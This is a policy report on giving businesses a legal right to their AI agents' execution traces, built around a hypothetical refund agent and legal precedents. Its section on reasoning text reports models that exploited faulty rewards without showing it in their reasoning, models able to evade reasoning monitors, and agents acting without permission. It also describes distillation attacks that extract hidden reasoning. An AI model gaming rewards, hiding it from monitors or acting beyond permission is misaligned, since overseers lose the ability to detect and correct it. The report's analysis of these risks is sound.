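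With the full record, the models found the origin in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu then cut the record down to a basic set of fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions. The models could still tell almost perfectly which runs had failed but found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. When Zhu and Pu instead removed only the record of what each component had chosen, every model scored zero. Removing the information about what each reference pointed to also lowered the scores, though how much varied widely between models.

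Part of this result follows from the design. The faulty runs came in pairs, and the two runs in each pair looked identical once the choices were hidden, so no reader could have told them apart. Zhu and Pu also chose a narrow set of fields, and a vendor that switched on OpenTelemetry's optional content would record more. But if a law guaranteed only the default fields, the retailer might get a record nearly useless for finding causes. The models spotted failures easily because each run ended with a check that reported the problem, and the refund run had no such check.

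A thin record can also lead to false accusations. Zhu and Pu gave the five models records that fitted two possible origins equally well. Two of the models always named one anyway, even when told to name a cause only if the evidence supported it. If a vendor and a retailer each asked an AI model to read such a record, they could get confident and opposite answers.

AgentStatus' *The State of AI Agent Reliability, Q2 2026* (2026) opens with a problem much like the retailer's, a support agent that confidently gives a customer the wrong returns policy. AgentStatus built a simple agent that would say on command that the capital of France was Berlin, and connected it to seven monitoring and testing products. One of them, Logfire, recorded the answer word for word and labelled it a successful operation. Another, Langfuse, used a second AI model to check the answer and correctly marked it false.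 AgentStatus, a monitoring firm that competes with the products it tested, still concludes that existing tools can't catch this kind of error. It objects that checks like Langfuse's run late, cover only a sample and were right just 80% to 90% of the time in its spot checks. A retailer looking for a fault that had lasted three months could accept the delay.

If the retailer used such a check, a second model that read only the refund trace would see a 60-day policy and a 45-day-old order, and would probably approve the refund. It would also need the current policy, which the retailer has but an outside reviewer might not. Chen and colleagues' reviewer also did slightly better with extra information. It named the decisive step in 30% of runs when it was told the correct answer to the task, and in 26% when it was not.

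### How far reasoning text reflects the cause

None of these comparisons measured how much the reasoning trace alone helps a reviewer. Chen and colleagues argue that recording the model's inputs matters more than showing its intermediate reasoning, but they did not test the two separately.

Reasoning text can help people find failures. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call that year's incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would probably have caught the activity.

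However, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its decision, as Ezell and colleagues also warn. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models with faulty rewards, and the models learned to exploit the faults. Another model then read their reasoning and tried to identify the exploitation. Its best score was 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and most of its errors were missed cases. In a task where models judged answers, the faulty reward encouraged bias based on which model had written each answer, but the reasoning rarely mentioned this. A stronger monitoring model helped only when the reasoning contained relevant information. The researchers deliberately trained these models badly, so the experiment shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

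Developers report that their models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease" in how well outsiders can monitor the model through its reasoning, and said the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning is still legible. Davies and Bearman also list evasion by the model as one known way this monitoring can fail.

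*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that when a vendor withholds an agent's reasoning, the real cause of a failure may lie in that reasoning and become visible only later in the run.

A deployer therefore has good reason to investigate if an agent writes in its reasoning that it plans to skip a check, but reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong. It would be risky for a retailer to drop a claim against its vendor on that basis. Reasoning is thus a lower priority for a right to telemetry than tool calls and retrieved context, at least for explaining failures like the wrong refund.

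Better evidence on this point would be fairly easy to produce. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five measures of how well outsiders can monitor their models. One is how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported all five measures between them, but no single company had reported them all.

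### Records that investigators need

Investigators of real incidents usually want more than a trace. Ezell and colleagues describe how an outside investigation of EchoLeak stalled for lack of records, and they list three kinds of information useful to investigators. The last column of the table applies their list to a right to telemetry.

| Kind of information | Examples | Would a right to the full trace provide it? |
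|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, users' messages, retrieved material, reasoning, tool requests, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding code | Mostly, if the right covers content |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, settings, history of changes, and a way to run the same agent again | Version and perhaps settings |
| Tool information | What the tool can do, how the agent got access, the tool's state before and after, and any errors | Requests, results and errors; the tool's owner may hold the rest |

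The upload and deletion history in the refund case belongs in the second row, so legislators would have to include it separately if they want the record to help settle who pays.

Ezell and colleagues don't think every incident report needs all of this. Some could contain just a redacted log, the exact version and some basic facts about the tools. They suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or using someone's account to make purchases. Paying out refunds might well count as riskier work too.

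Small details in a record can affect what needs fixing. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm, one following unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. Without those details, the two might be grouped together in a database, although engineers would need to fix different things.

Full records don't guarantee an explanation either. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI had its own training records and the model itself, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part". A customer's traces would have shown the flattery and perhaps the date it began, but not the cause, which lay in training.

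Sidhu and colleagues add that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk. Someone has to work out what happened in each case and look for patterns across cases. They say the methods for doing this with AI are still at an early stage.

### Whether anyone reads the logs

There seem to be few surveys of how often organisations read their logs, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The State Department caught the Storm-0558 hackers by searching its logs. But OpenAI, which had access to its own agents' reasoning, was not running the monitoring system that it thinks would have caught the Hugging Face activity. If a leading AI company can leave such a gap in its monitoring, many small retailers will probably leave larger ones.

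Neither the retailer nor an outside assessor can practically read every run. Zhang and colleagues' experts needed 27 minutes per failure. At that rate, reading a 1% sample of one day's runs would take nine hours, though refund runs are shorter than those the experts read.

Software could select runs for a person to review, but general-purpose detectors are not yet good at this for customer service. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 660 runs from tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Given one failed and one successful run, the best detector would rank the failed one as more suspicious about two times in three, while guessing would be right half the time. On software tasks, the best detector would be right 85% of the time. Many of these detectors use the length and structure of a run and ignore the meaning of its text, so a system that reads the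 text might do better.

The retailer can do much better than that because it knows what makes a refund correct. The order lookup gives the delivery date and the refund call gives the payment date, so a short program could flag every refund made more than 30 days after delivery. With that check, the retailer would have found the problem in March. The program needs only the tool calls, which the retailer could collect at its own gateway.

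To find out why the refunds were wrong, a staff member would then open one or two of the flagged runs and look at what the agent had retrieved. They would find the old policy and could then search all the other traces for the same file. This would also find runs in which the agent told a customer about the 60-day window but didn't issue a refund. The search takes no AI or expertise, but the vendor must have recorded the text of each retrieved document, or at least its version.

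## What disclosure would expose: trade secrets and personal data

If an agent issues wrong refunds because it used an outdated policy, the record that shows this also contains the vendor's instructions to the agent and the customer's messages. Vendors can object that disclosing the record would give competitors know-how that took time and money to develop. The people whose messages and purchases appear in it may also have reasons to object.

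### What a competitor could learn

The vendor's standing instructions to the model may run to several pages and reflect months of trial and error on matters such as when to pass an angry customer to a person. The vendor also writes descriptions of what each tool does and when the model should use it. A competitor with the instructions and tool descriptions could copy much of the product without repeating the work.

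The sequence of steps reveals less at first, since one run shows only that this agent looks up the order before it searches for the policy. Several thousand runs would show how it divides up most kinds of request, which jobs it gives to sub-agents, and which model it uses for each.

Vendors guard reasoning text most closely. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) notes that this text may repeat standing instructions, safety policies or private details from the conversation. But the main reason vendors give for hiding it is that rivals could use it to train their own models.

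### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it learns to do what the other can. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls distillation adversarial when outsiders do it covertly, often in breach of the developer's terms. Reasoning text is a prime target because it shows how the model reached an answer.

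Companies present this as both a business and a safety issue. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* in September 2026 that extracting a model's reasoning can expose information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Two months later, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, it described protecting exact reasoning as important for cyber safety. Anthropic argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping with bioweapons.

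The reported scale has grown quickly. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, another 23 million over the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million over 14 days to DeepSeek. The campaigns also targeted tool use, so a sequence of tool calls probably has some value to a copier even without the reasoning.

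These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and outsiders can't check the counts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot. But US security agencies have made the same general accusation. According to MeriTalk, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint warning on 8 September naming six Chinese companies that they said had extracted data across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. So large-scale copying has probably occurred, even if some of the numbers are wrong.

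It is much less clear that hiding a model's reasoning prevents copying. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on reasoning they had reconstructed from a commercial model's answers and summaries. It scored 52.4% on a set of maths problems, compared with 16.4% when trained on the answers and summaries alone. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that reconstructed reasoning helped about as much as the full original once a copier trained its model further.

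However, O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that when OpenAI trained models on coding and defensive security tasks, those given exact reasoning did better than those given summaries, even after some further training. The two results may be compatible, since OpenAI compared exact reasoning with high-level summaries rather than with reconstructed reasoning. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, showing deployers the full text would add little to the danger. But a vendor could also conclude that it should hide the summaries, which would leave deployers worse off than now.

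Vendors have made hidden reasoning harder to extract. O'Shei reports that attacks in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic cites early evidence that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

The retailer's traces would be a poor source for anyone trying to copy the model. At 2,000 runs a day and ten steps a run, the retailer would need more than 20 years to produce as many exchanges as Anthropic attributes to Alibaba in three months, and nearly all of the retailer's exchanges would be about returns. A monitor that pooled traces from all 100 of the vendor's customers would collect that many in about 11 weeks, so it would need much stricter controls.

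A bigger problem is that if the law entitled every deployer to full reasoning text, distillers could ask for it too. They already pose as ordinary customers, and anyone with an account could claim to be a deployer. Identity checks would help, but Anthropic has found distillers using accounts and access keys that belong to legitimate companies.

This is a good argument for leaving exact reasoning out of a general right, but a weak one for leaving out tool calls. Anthropic's tracing export sends customers a record of every tool use, while its developer interface returns Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form, as the company explains in *Preserved thinking*. Anthropic evidently thinks it can share tool records with paying customers without revealing Claude's reasoning.

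O'Shei objects to leaving out the reasoning because users pay for this text and it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. That sign would matter to a deployer trying to stop an agent before it deletes something. But it isn't reliable, since OpenAI acknowledges that its Astra models could evade monitors of their reasoning in adversarial tests.

### What the law protects as a trade secret

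Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, a company's information is a trade secret only if it meets three tests. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or be able to get it easily. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law has a similar definition.

The vendor's standing instructions could pass all three tests if the vendor has kept them from customers. If a few well-chosen questions can get the agent to recite them, they may not pass the third.

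Most of the refund trace would fail the first test, at least against the retailer. The order number, delivery date and price came from the retailer's database, and the retailer wrote both versions of the returns policy. The payment company already shows the retailer the refund. If these entries contain a trade secret, it is more likely to be the retailer's, because they show what the retailer sells and how often customers return it.

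The vendor has a better argument about the combination, because the directive also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of components that are individually well known. A vendor could claim that the order of the steps is secret even though the retailer supplied most of the data. But the directive allows people to learn a secret by observing or testing a product that is available to the public, although a contract may sometimes restrict this. A retailer with its own gateway could also record much of the sequence without the vendor's help.

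Even a genuine trade secret doesn't rule out a telemetry right. The EU Trade Secrets Directive treats acquiring a trade secret as lawful where EU or national law requires or allows it, so legislators could require disclosure and attach conditions to protect the vendor.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the credit company cited trade secrecy to avoid explaining the result. The court held that a company making such a claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling concerns individuals' rights under data-protection law, so the retailer couldn't rely on it. But the same approach would suit telemetry, because the vendor alone wouldn't decide whether its secrecy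 claim was valid.

### Customers, staff and bystanders

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the retailer is normally the "controller" of its customers' data, meaning it decides why and how the data is used. The vendor is normally a "processor", which handles the data on the retailer's instructions. The vendor therefore has little basis for citing privacy when it refuses to show the retailer its own customers' orders. Privacy is a stronger objection to sending the record to a third-party monitor, or to collecting details that nobody needs.

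The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits an organisation to the personal data necessary for its purpose. This principle is hard to apply to a trace because the customer chooses what to type. Someone returning headphones might mention a recent ear operation, which is health data and has extra protection. If the vendor keeps every model input in full, that detail could appear ten times in the record of a ten-step run.

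A trace may name people who have never dealt with the retailer, such as a neighbour who took in a customer's parcel. An agent that sorts a company's email will read messages from clients, job applicants and employees' families, few of whom will know that its work is logged.

Employees may worry instead that traces will be used to monitor them. If the retailer requires a manager to approve large refunds, the trace will show who approved each one and how long they took. The retailer could use this to check whether the approvals were real, but also to rank its managers by speed. A coding agent's trace could show when a programmer started work and what they asked the agent, including questions they were embarrassed to ask a colleague.

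European law restricts this kind of monitoring. Under the GDPR, an employer that collects data for one purpose generally cannot use it for an incompatible one. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had monitored a messaging account meant for customers' enquiries and recorded an employee's messages to his brother and fiancée. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect the employee's privacy, partly because they had not established whether the employer had told him about the monitoring in advance.

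A telemetry law could deal with much of this by barring deployers from using traces to assess individual staff, except when investigating a particular incident. Without such a limit, employees might switch to unrecorded agents, which would leave the deployer knowing less than before.

### How long to keep the record

The GDPR also requires organisations to delete or anonymise personal data once they no longer need it for their purpose, though it sets no general time limit. This requirement is in tension with the minimum storage period that a right to telemetry on request would need, such as the AI Act's six months.

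A six-month minimum that applied to everything would create a large store of private conversations. The hypothetical vendor handles 200,000 runs a day, so it would hold records of about 36 million, most of which nobody would ever question. A law requiring this storage could give the vendor a legal basis for it, but legislators would still have to show that storing so much was necessary.

A better rule would set different retention periods for different parts of the trace. Suppose the vendor deleted customers' messages after 30 days but kept dates, amounts and the identity of each retrieved document for six months. On 14 June, the retailer could still find every wrong refund since 1 March and see that the agent had used the old policy. It would have customers' messages only from 15 May, so it could not tell whether a customer had persuaded the agent to make an exception in April.

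The retailer should also be able to stop the deletion of particular runs once it suspects a fault. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply to data an organisation needs for a legal claim. That exception would cover a dispute with the vendor over the wrong refunds, but it wouldn't justify keeping every conversation in case a dispute arose.

### Copies as targets for thieves

A trace can be more useful to a thief than an ordinary customer list because it may contain working passwords. According to Anthropic's September findings, an engineer at a large Chinese company used what appeared to be Moonshot's model, but Moonshot had secretly forwarded the requests to Claude. The requests contained internal code and live login details from several companies. If the retailer's traces contained the refund tool's access key, someone who stole the traces might be able to issue refunds.

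There is also a market for these records. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Intermediaries such as third-party applications had logged and sold the exchanges. A dishonest monitoring company could sell deployers' traces too. This is a reason to bar monitors from selling or training on the traces they receive, and to check that they comply.

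Keeping all the data with the vendor isn't safe either. Anthropic describes a break-in at one software provider in which criminals took data from roughly 200 of its customer organisations. If 100 retailers held copies of their own traces, a thief who broke into one would get only that retailer's data. But the vendor would still have its own store, so the right would add 100 targets without removing the original, and some of the retailers would probably have weaker security than the vendor.

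The retailer would also take on new duties. It would usually have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours if someone stole its copy of the traces, and it would have to search them if a customer asked for their personal data. A small shop might reasonably prefer to leave the record with the vendor and retrieve only the runs it needed, provided the vendor kept them long enough.

### The refund run, line by line

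Most of these risks affect only part of the record. The table shows the least restrictive way to protect both each line of the refund run and the standing instructions sent with every model call.

| Part of the record | What it could expose | Least restrictive protection | What an investigator would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The vendor's know-how | Give a version number instead of the text | Whether the instructions favoured the more generous policy |
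| Customer's message | Identity, and perhaps health | Mask personal details; delete the text after 30 days | Signs of persuasion or a planted instruction, if the masking is too broad or the text has gone |
| Order lookup | Purchase history and a database password | Remove the password and replace the customer's name with a code | Almost nothing |
| Policy search | How the vendor ranks documents | Remove the ranking scores but keep the document | Why the old policy ranked above the new one |
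| Reasoning | Material for distillation, and customer details | Provide a summary | Plans to skip a check, and ideas the model rejected |
| Refund call | Payment details and an access key | Remove both but keep the amount, time and result | Almost nothing |
| Final answer | Customer details | Mask them | Very little |

Even with all these protections, the retailer could still see that the agent had found a 60-day policy and paid £129 because of it. So neither the vendor's trade secrets nor the customer's privacy justifies withholding the whole trace. But the retailer might not be able to tell why the search returned the old policy, which could determine who pays.

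If the vendor does the redacting, it could label an embarrassing search result as confidential, and the retailer would have no way to judge the claim. The vendor should at least have to mark each gap, state what kind of information it removed and give a reason. Someone outside the vendor could then check a sample of the gaps.

Hashes can sometimes replace content. If the vendor recorded a hash of the retrieved policy instead of its text, the retailer could hash its own two versions and see which one matched. Search software often splits documents into pieces, so the vendor would have to hash the file exactly as the retailer uploaded it. The method fails when the retailer has no copy to compare. If the agent had obeyed instructions hidden in a web page that had since changed, the hash would show only that the page was different.

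Hashes also give poor protection to short items. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit order numbers, so a computer that tries a million a second could find the one behind a given hash in under two minutes. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but then only someone with the key can check whether an item matches a hash.

Summaries protect reasoning text but omit most of its detail. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden text held about five times as much reasoning as the summary users could see. A summary that mentioned "a 60-day returns window" would be enough to solve the refund case, but its designer would have to know in advance that the number of days would matter.

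Under confidentiality terms, the retailer and its investigators can still see everything. But the terms could prevent the retailer from warning other shops or showing the trace to a regulator, and a law should forbid terms that go that far. Confidentiality terms also work better with honest customers than with distillers, who are already breaking the vendors' terms of service.

The retailer could instead inspect the record on the vendor's computers without taking a copy. Courts do something similar in trade-secret cases by limiting who may read the documents. Inspection would work well for the standing instructions, since an expert could read a few pages and report whether they caused the fault. It would work badly for finding 105 wrong refunds among thousands of runs, unless the expert could run their own searches. Inspection alone would also leave the retailer without evidence if the vendor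 later deleted or altered the record.

Another option might be for whoever holds the account with the model's host to keep the model's encrypted reasoning, which the host could decrypt for a neutral expert in a dispute. Anthropic doesn't describe any such service. It also describes part of what it returns to customers as a reference that its systems use to look up the reasoning, so the customer's copy might be useless once Anthropic had deleted the original.

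### The Data Act's procedure for trade secrets

Legislators already have a model for settling these arguments in Article 4 of the EU's Data Act, which sets out a procedure for data that contains trade secrets. The Act's rules on connected products would not cover the refund agent, but most of the procedure could be adapted to traces.

By default, the customer gets the data. The company that holds it, or the owner of the secret if that is someone else, must identify which parts are secret. The two sides then agree on proportionate protections, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict rules on access. In the refund case, the vendor might mark its standing instructions and ranking scores as secret and ask the retailer to let only two named people read them.

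If the company and the customer can't agree on protections, or if the customer breaks the agreement, the company can withhold the data it has identified as secret or suspend sharing it. It must give its reasons in writing and notify the public authority responsible. It can refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, if it shows that it is highly likely to suffer serious economic damage despite the protections. The refusal must concern specific data and rest on objective evidence, so a vendor couldn't refuse to share any traces just because its product is valuable.

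The customer can challenge a refusal before the authority or in court, or agree with the company to use a dispute-settlement body. The Act also bars customers from using the data to develop a competing connected product. A telemetry law could similarly bar customers from using traces to train a rival model or build a rival agent.

The procedure would need some changes. The platform vendor may hold reasoning text that the model's host regards as secret, so the host would need a way to argue for keeping it secret. Looking at one request at a time is also a poor way to guard against distillation, because a single refund trace does almost no damage while millions of traces might do a lot. It would be simpler to exclude exact reasoning text from the ordinary right and let an independent expert see it when a particular investigation requires it.

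The procedure could also be slow. The Act requires companies and authorities to act "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days for these decisions. A retailer losing £129 a day can't wait months to learn whether a ranking score is a trade secret. A telemetry law could require the vendor to hand over the undisputed parts immediately, which in this case would include the old policy.

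## What happened when other industries had to open their records

The Data Act has applied only since September 2025, so there is little evidence of how its procedure works in practice. Some other rules are older. For 20 years or more, the card industry and US regulators have made companies log activity on their own computers. Car owners in the US have rights over some of their vehicles' data, and airliners have carried crash recorders since the 1960s.

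### Logs that customers never see

Companies that store, process or transmit payment-card data must follow PCI DSS, a security standard created by the card networks. Under its Requirement 10, each log entry must identify the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether the event succeeded, where it came from and what data or system it affected. Companies must protect the log from changes, review the most important entries daily and keep the log for 12 months, with the latest three months ready to search immediately.

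If the payment company logged the headphones refund this way, an entry would show that the agent's account paid a refund on that order at 10:02:07. It would have no field for the returns policy behind the decision. The payment company's staff and its security assessors could read the log, but the retailer and its customer would have no right to see it.

PCI DSS gives customers access to their logs when they share a hosting company's systems with other customers. The host must turn on logging for each customer by default, tell customers where their logs are and keep each customer's logs private from the others. The same rule would suit hosted agents, which usually share systems too.

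The card networks enforce PCI DSS through contracts, which supports the argument that telemetry doesn't need a statute. But the networks can do that because a shop can't take card payments without them. The nearest equivalent for agents would be a model company requiring every platform that uses its models to share traces with customers.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US federal law on medical privacy, is much vaguer. It requires hospitals, insurers and their technology suppliers to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient data. It doesn't list the events to record or say how long to keep the logs. A supplier has to log activity in its own systems, but a hospital generally can't read those logs unless its contract gives it access.

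Patients can ask a hospital for a partial list of the outsiders it gave their data to, but not for the log of who opened their record. In 2011 the US health department proposed letting them see that too, in an "access report". Hospitals and insurers objected that the reports would be expensive and that few patients wanted them, and in 2018 the department said it intended to withdraw the proposal. The objection succeeded even though hospitals already had to keep logs, and vendors would probably make the same objection to a right to telemetry.

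Some evidence suggests that reading these logs changes behaviour. In 2022, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai reported a trial at a large US medical centre, where software had flagged employees who opened patients' records without authorisation. About 2% of those who received a warning email did it again, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Culbertson ran a company that sells such monitoring, but the difference is very large. The benefit came from somebody acting on the log, which a duty to keep one doesn't guarantee. PCI DSS doesn't seem to have had a similar trial, so its effect on card fraud is hard to separate from that of other security measures.

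### Brokers' records and the outside party with access

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a stricter rule for brokers, Rule 17a-4, which requires them to keep records such as trades and business messages, mostly for three or six years. From 1997, brokers that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC (2022) amended the rule to also allow systems that permit changes but can always recreate the original record. If an agent vendor used such a system, it could change the returns window in a trace from 60 days to 30, but the system would still have to be able to recreate the original trace showing 60 days.

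Brokers may have welcomed the choice because, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2022), they had long seen little benefit in unalterable copies. A rule that names one storage technology can evidently last for 25 years, which is a good reason for a telemetry law to specify what a record must prove without naming a technology.

The rule also dealt with brokers that refused to cooperate. According to FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), a broker that kept its records only electronically had to have an independent third party promise to give them to regulators on request and to provide access if the broker failed to. Since the 2022 amendment, a designated executive of the broker can make the promise instead. The executive must be able to get the records directly or through a specialist on their staff.

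The change probably made compliance cheaper, but it weakened the safeguard, because the executive works for the firm that might want to hide something. The original arrangement would suit deployers better. If the retailer's vendor went out of business or refused to hand over a trace, a neutral company with access to the vendor's records could still supply it.

The amendment also covers brokers that keep records on a cloud company's computers, the closest match in these rules to a hosted agent. The cloud company can file a simplified promise to regulators, but only if the broker has "independent access" to its records. Under the SEC's definition, a broker doesn't have independent access if it has to ask the cloud company to transfer a copy or decrypt a file. The cloud company must also acknowledge that the records belong to the broker, and must not obstruct regulators who come to collect them.

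A telemetry law could copy this definition almost word for word. Salesforce's export of the last 72 hours might then count as independent access for those hours, but a vendor that answered requests by email would not qualify. However, the rule covers only records that a broker already has a duty to keep. If a broker used a hosted agent, those records would probably include the agent's messages to clients, but they might not include its reasoning or the documents it retrieved. The rule also gives the broker's clients no access.

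The SEC has enforced its record-keeping rules heavily, but dozens of large firms still broke them. In December 2021 it fined JPMorgan's brokerage business $125 million because staff had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email without keeping the messages. Over the next three years it fined more than 100 firms a total of around $2 billion. Unalterable storage could not have prevented these violations, because the messages never entered it. There also seems to be no study of whether Rule 17a-4 has reduced fraud.

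### Crash data that belongs to the driver

Cars are a better precedent for a customer's right. Many have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of information about a crash, such as the car's speed and whether the driver braked. The carmaker builds the recorder and chooses its software, much as a vendor writes the software that logs its agent.

US law doesn't require carmakers to install event data recorders. The legal news site JD Supra reports that regulators proposed making them compulsory from 2014 but never finished the rule, and that by some estimates most passenger cars already had them. If a car has one, federal rules govern what it stores and how people can retrieve the data. Nelson Law's *Who Owns Your Black Box Data?* explains that the recorder must store the data in a readily usable form, and that the carmaker must make sure a retrieval tool is available to buy. These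 tools can cost thousands of dollars, so a driver who wants the data usually has to pay a specialist.

The U.S. Congress' *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015) later made the data in a car's recorder the property of the car's owner or, if the car is leased, of the lessee. This is an interesting precedent for hosted agents, which customers also rent, because the law gives the crash data to the lessee even though the leasing company owns the car.

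Other people need permission to read the data, with a few exceptions. EPIC's *Senate Committee Approves Modest Driver Privacy Bill* (2015), from a US privacy organisation, lists these as court or administrative orders, federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic research. Under the bill, investigators and researchers had to remove personal information. A telemetry law could include a similar list of cases in which a regulator or researcher could see a deployer's traces without its consent.

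Even this simple rule left some doubt about who could consent. The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the Act requires permission from "an owner", who may not have owned the car at the time of the accident. So an insurer that takes over a wreck might be able to consent. The National Law Review notes that when an employee drives their own car for work, the data may belong to the employee and not the employer. The same problem arises with AI agents when a company is sold or a contractor sets up an agent in the contractor's own account.

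There is no good estimate of the 2015 Act's effect on safety, which wasn't its main purpose. Recorders may themselves help when drivers know somebody will look at the data. In a trial in Belgium and the Netherlands that Wouters and Bos published in 2000, vehicle fleets with recorders had about 20% fewer accidents, though results varied between fleets. Software agents don't work more carefully because a manager is watching, so any benefit for them would have to come from people finding and fixing faults.

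A crash recorder also sits inside the owner's car, where an investigator can plug in a tool. Modern cars send much of their other data straight to the carmaker by mobile network, a system called telematics. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) describes the case of Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter whose family owned a Chevrolet. The car's app gave Hill no access to driving records, but the data company LexisNexis had details of 203 of the family's trips. A hosted agent is much more like this than like the crash recorder, because the customer uses the product and the company holds the record.

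### The fight over car data in Massachusetts

In 2012, Massachusetts voters passed a law requiring carmakers to give independent repair shops and owners the same repair data as dealerships. According to GAO's *Vehicle Repair*, a 2024 report from Congress's audit agency, carmakers and repair associations signed a national agreement in 2014 extending those terms to the rest of the country. The agreement wasn't binding, but most of the carmakers and repair businesses that GAO interviewed said independent shops had generally had what they needed since then. The Massachusetts law thus seems to have led to better voluntary terms in other states.

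The 2012 law relied on a socket in the car where mechanics plug in a diagnostic tool. As carmakers moved to telematics, repair shops worried that the socket would no longer be enough. In November 2020, nearly three-quarters of voters approved a second law, after carmakers spent $25 million opposing it, according to the Office of Sen. Warren (2023).

The new Massachusetts law applies to cars with telematics from the 2022 model year onwards. It requires a standard "open access platform" that lets owners see their car's repair data through a phone app. Owners can also give an independent repair shop access for the length of the repair or another agreed period. The law covers only data related to diagnosis, repair or maintenance.

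Each of these terms has an equivalent for agents. The repair shop is like a third-party monitor that a deployer appoints for a particular investigation, and the limit to repair data is like limiting telemetry to what a deployer needs to supervise its agent. Under the law, a carmaker also owes $10,000 or three times the damages, whichever is greater, each time it wrongly denies access. A similar minimum would be very useful to a retailer that could not prove its losses without the missing trace.

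The law also requires that owners and repair shops be able to send commands to parts of the car when a repair calls for it. That gave carmakers their strongest objection. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), wrote in August 2023 that its concerns arose from the ability to send commands that affect critical safety systems remotely and to many vehicles at once. In an earlier letter quoted by Mondaq, it had warned that attackers could make vehicles operate dangerously, and said that federal safety law overrode the state's.

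NHTSA changed its position after talks with Massachusetts. It accepted that carmakers could comply with the state's law using a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, because an attacker would then have to be near each car. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023) confirmed the same day that this was one way to comply. Some members of Congress objected in a letter that the compromise put independent shops at a disadvantage, since carmakers would keep their remote access (Office of Rep. Auchincloss, 2023). NHTSA had said that it did not regard independent shops as riskier than dealers or carmakers.

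A telemetry law could avoid most of this argument, because the retailer wants to read what its agent did and doesn't need to send commands to the vendor's platform. A read-only feed could still leak personal data or passwords, but a thief could not use it to take over every agent on the platform. The objection would be stronger if legislators also let monitors stop a running agent.

#### Five years in court

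The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued within weeks of the vote. It argued that the technology the law required did not exist, so carmakers could not obey both the state law and federal safety law. The state began enforcing the law on 1 June 2023 while the case continued.

In February 2025 a federal judge ruled for Massachusetts, finding that the carmakers' group had no standing to sue and had not proved that the law obstructed federal aims (MLex, *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked*, 2025). The attorney general called the ruling a "significant victory" for voters, according to the Boston radio station WBUR (2025), while the carmakers said it would create security risks for their customers.

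The carmakers appealed. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) describes the hearing on 3 February 2026. The law bars carmakers from requiring their own authorisation for access to a car's diagnostic system unless an unaffiliated body runs a standard authorisation system for all makes. The carmakers argued that because no such system existed, the law in effect stopped them from controlling access at all. The state replied that a carmaker could comply by switching off telematics in Massachusetts, and one judge was "troubled" by that result.

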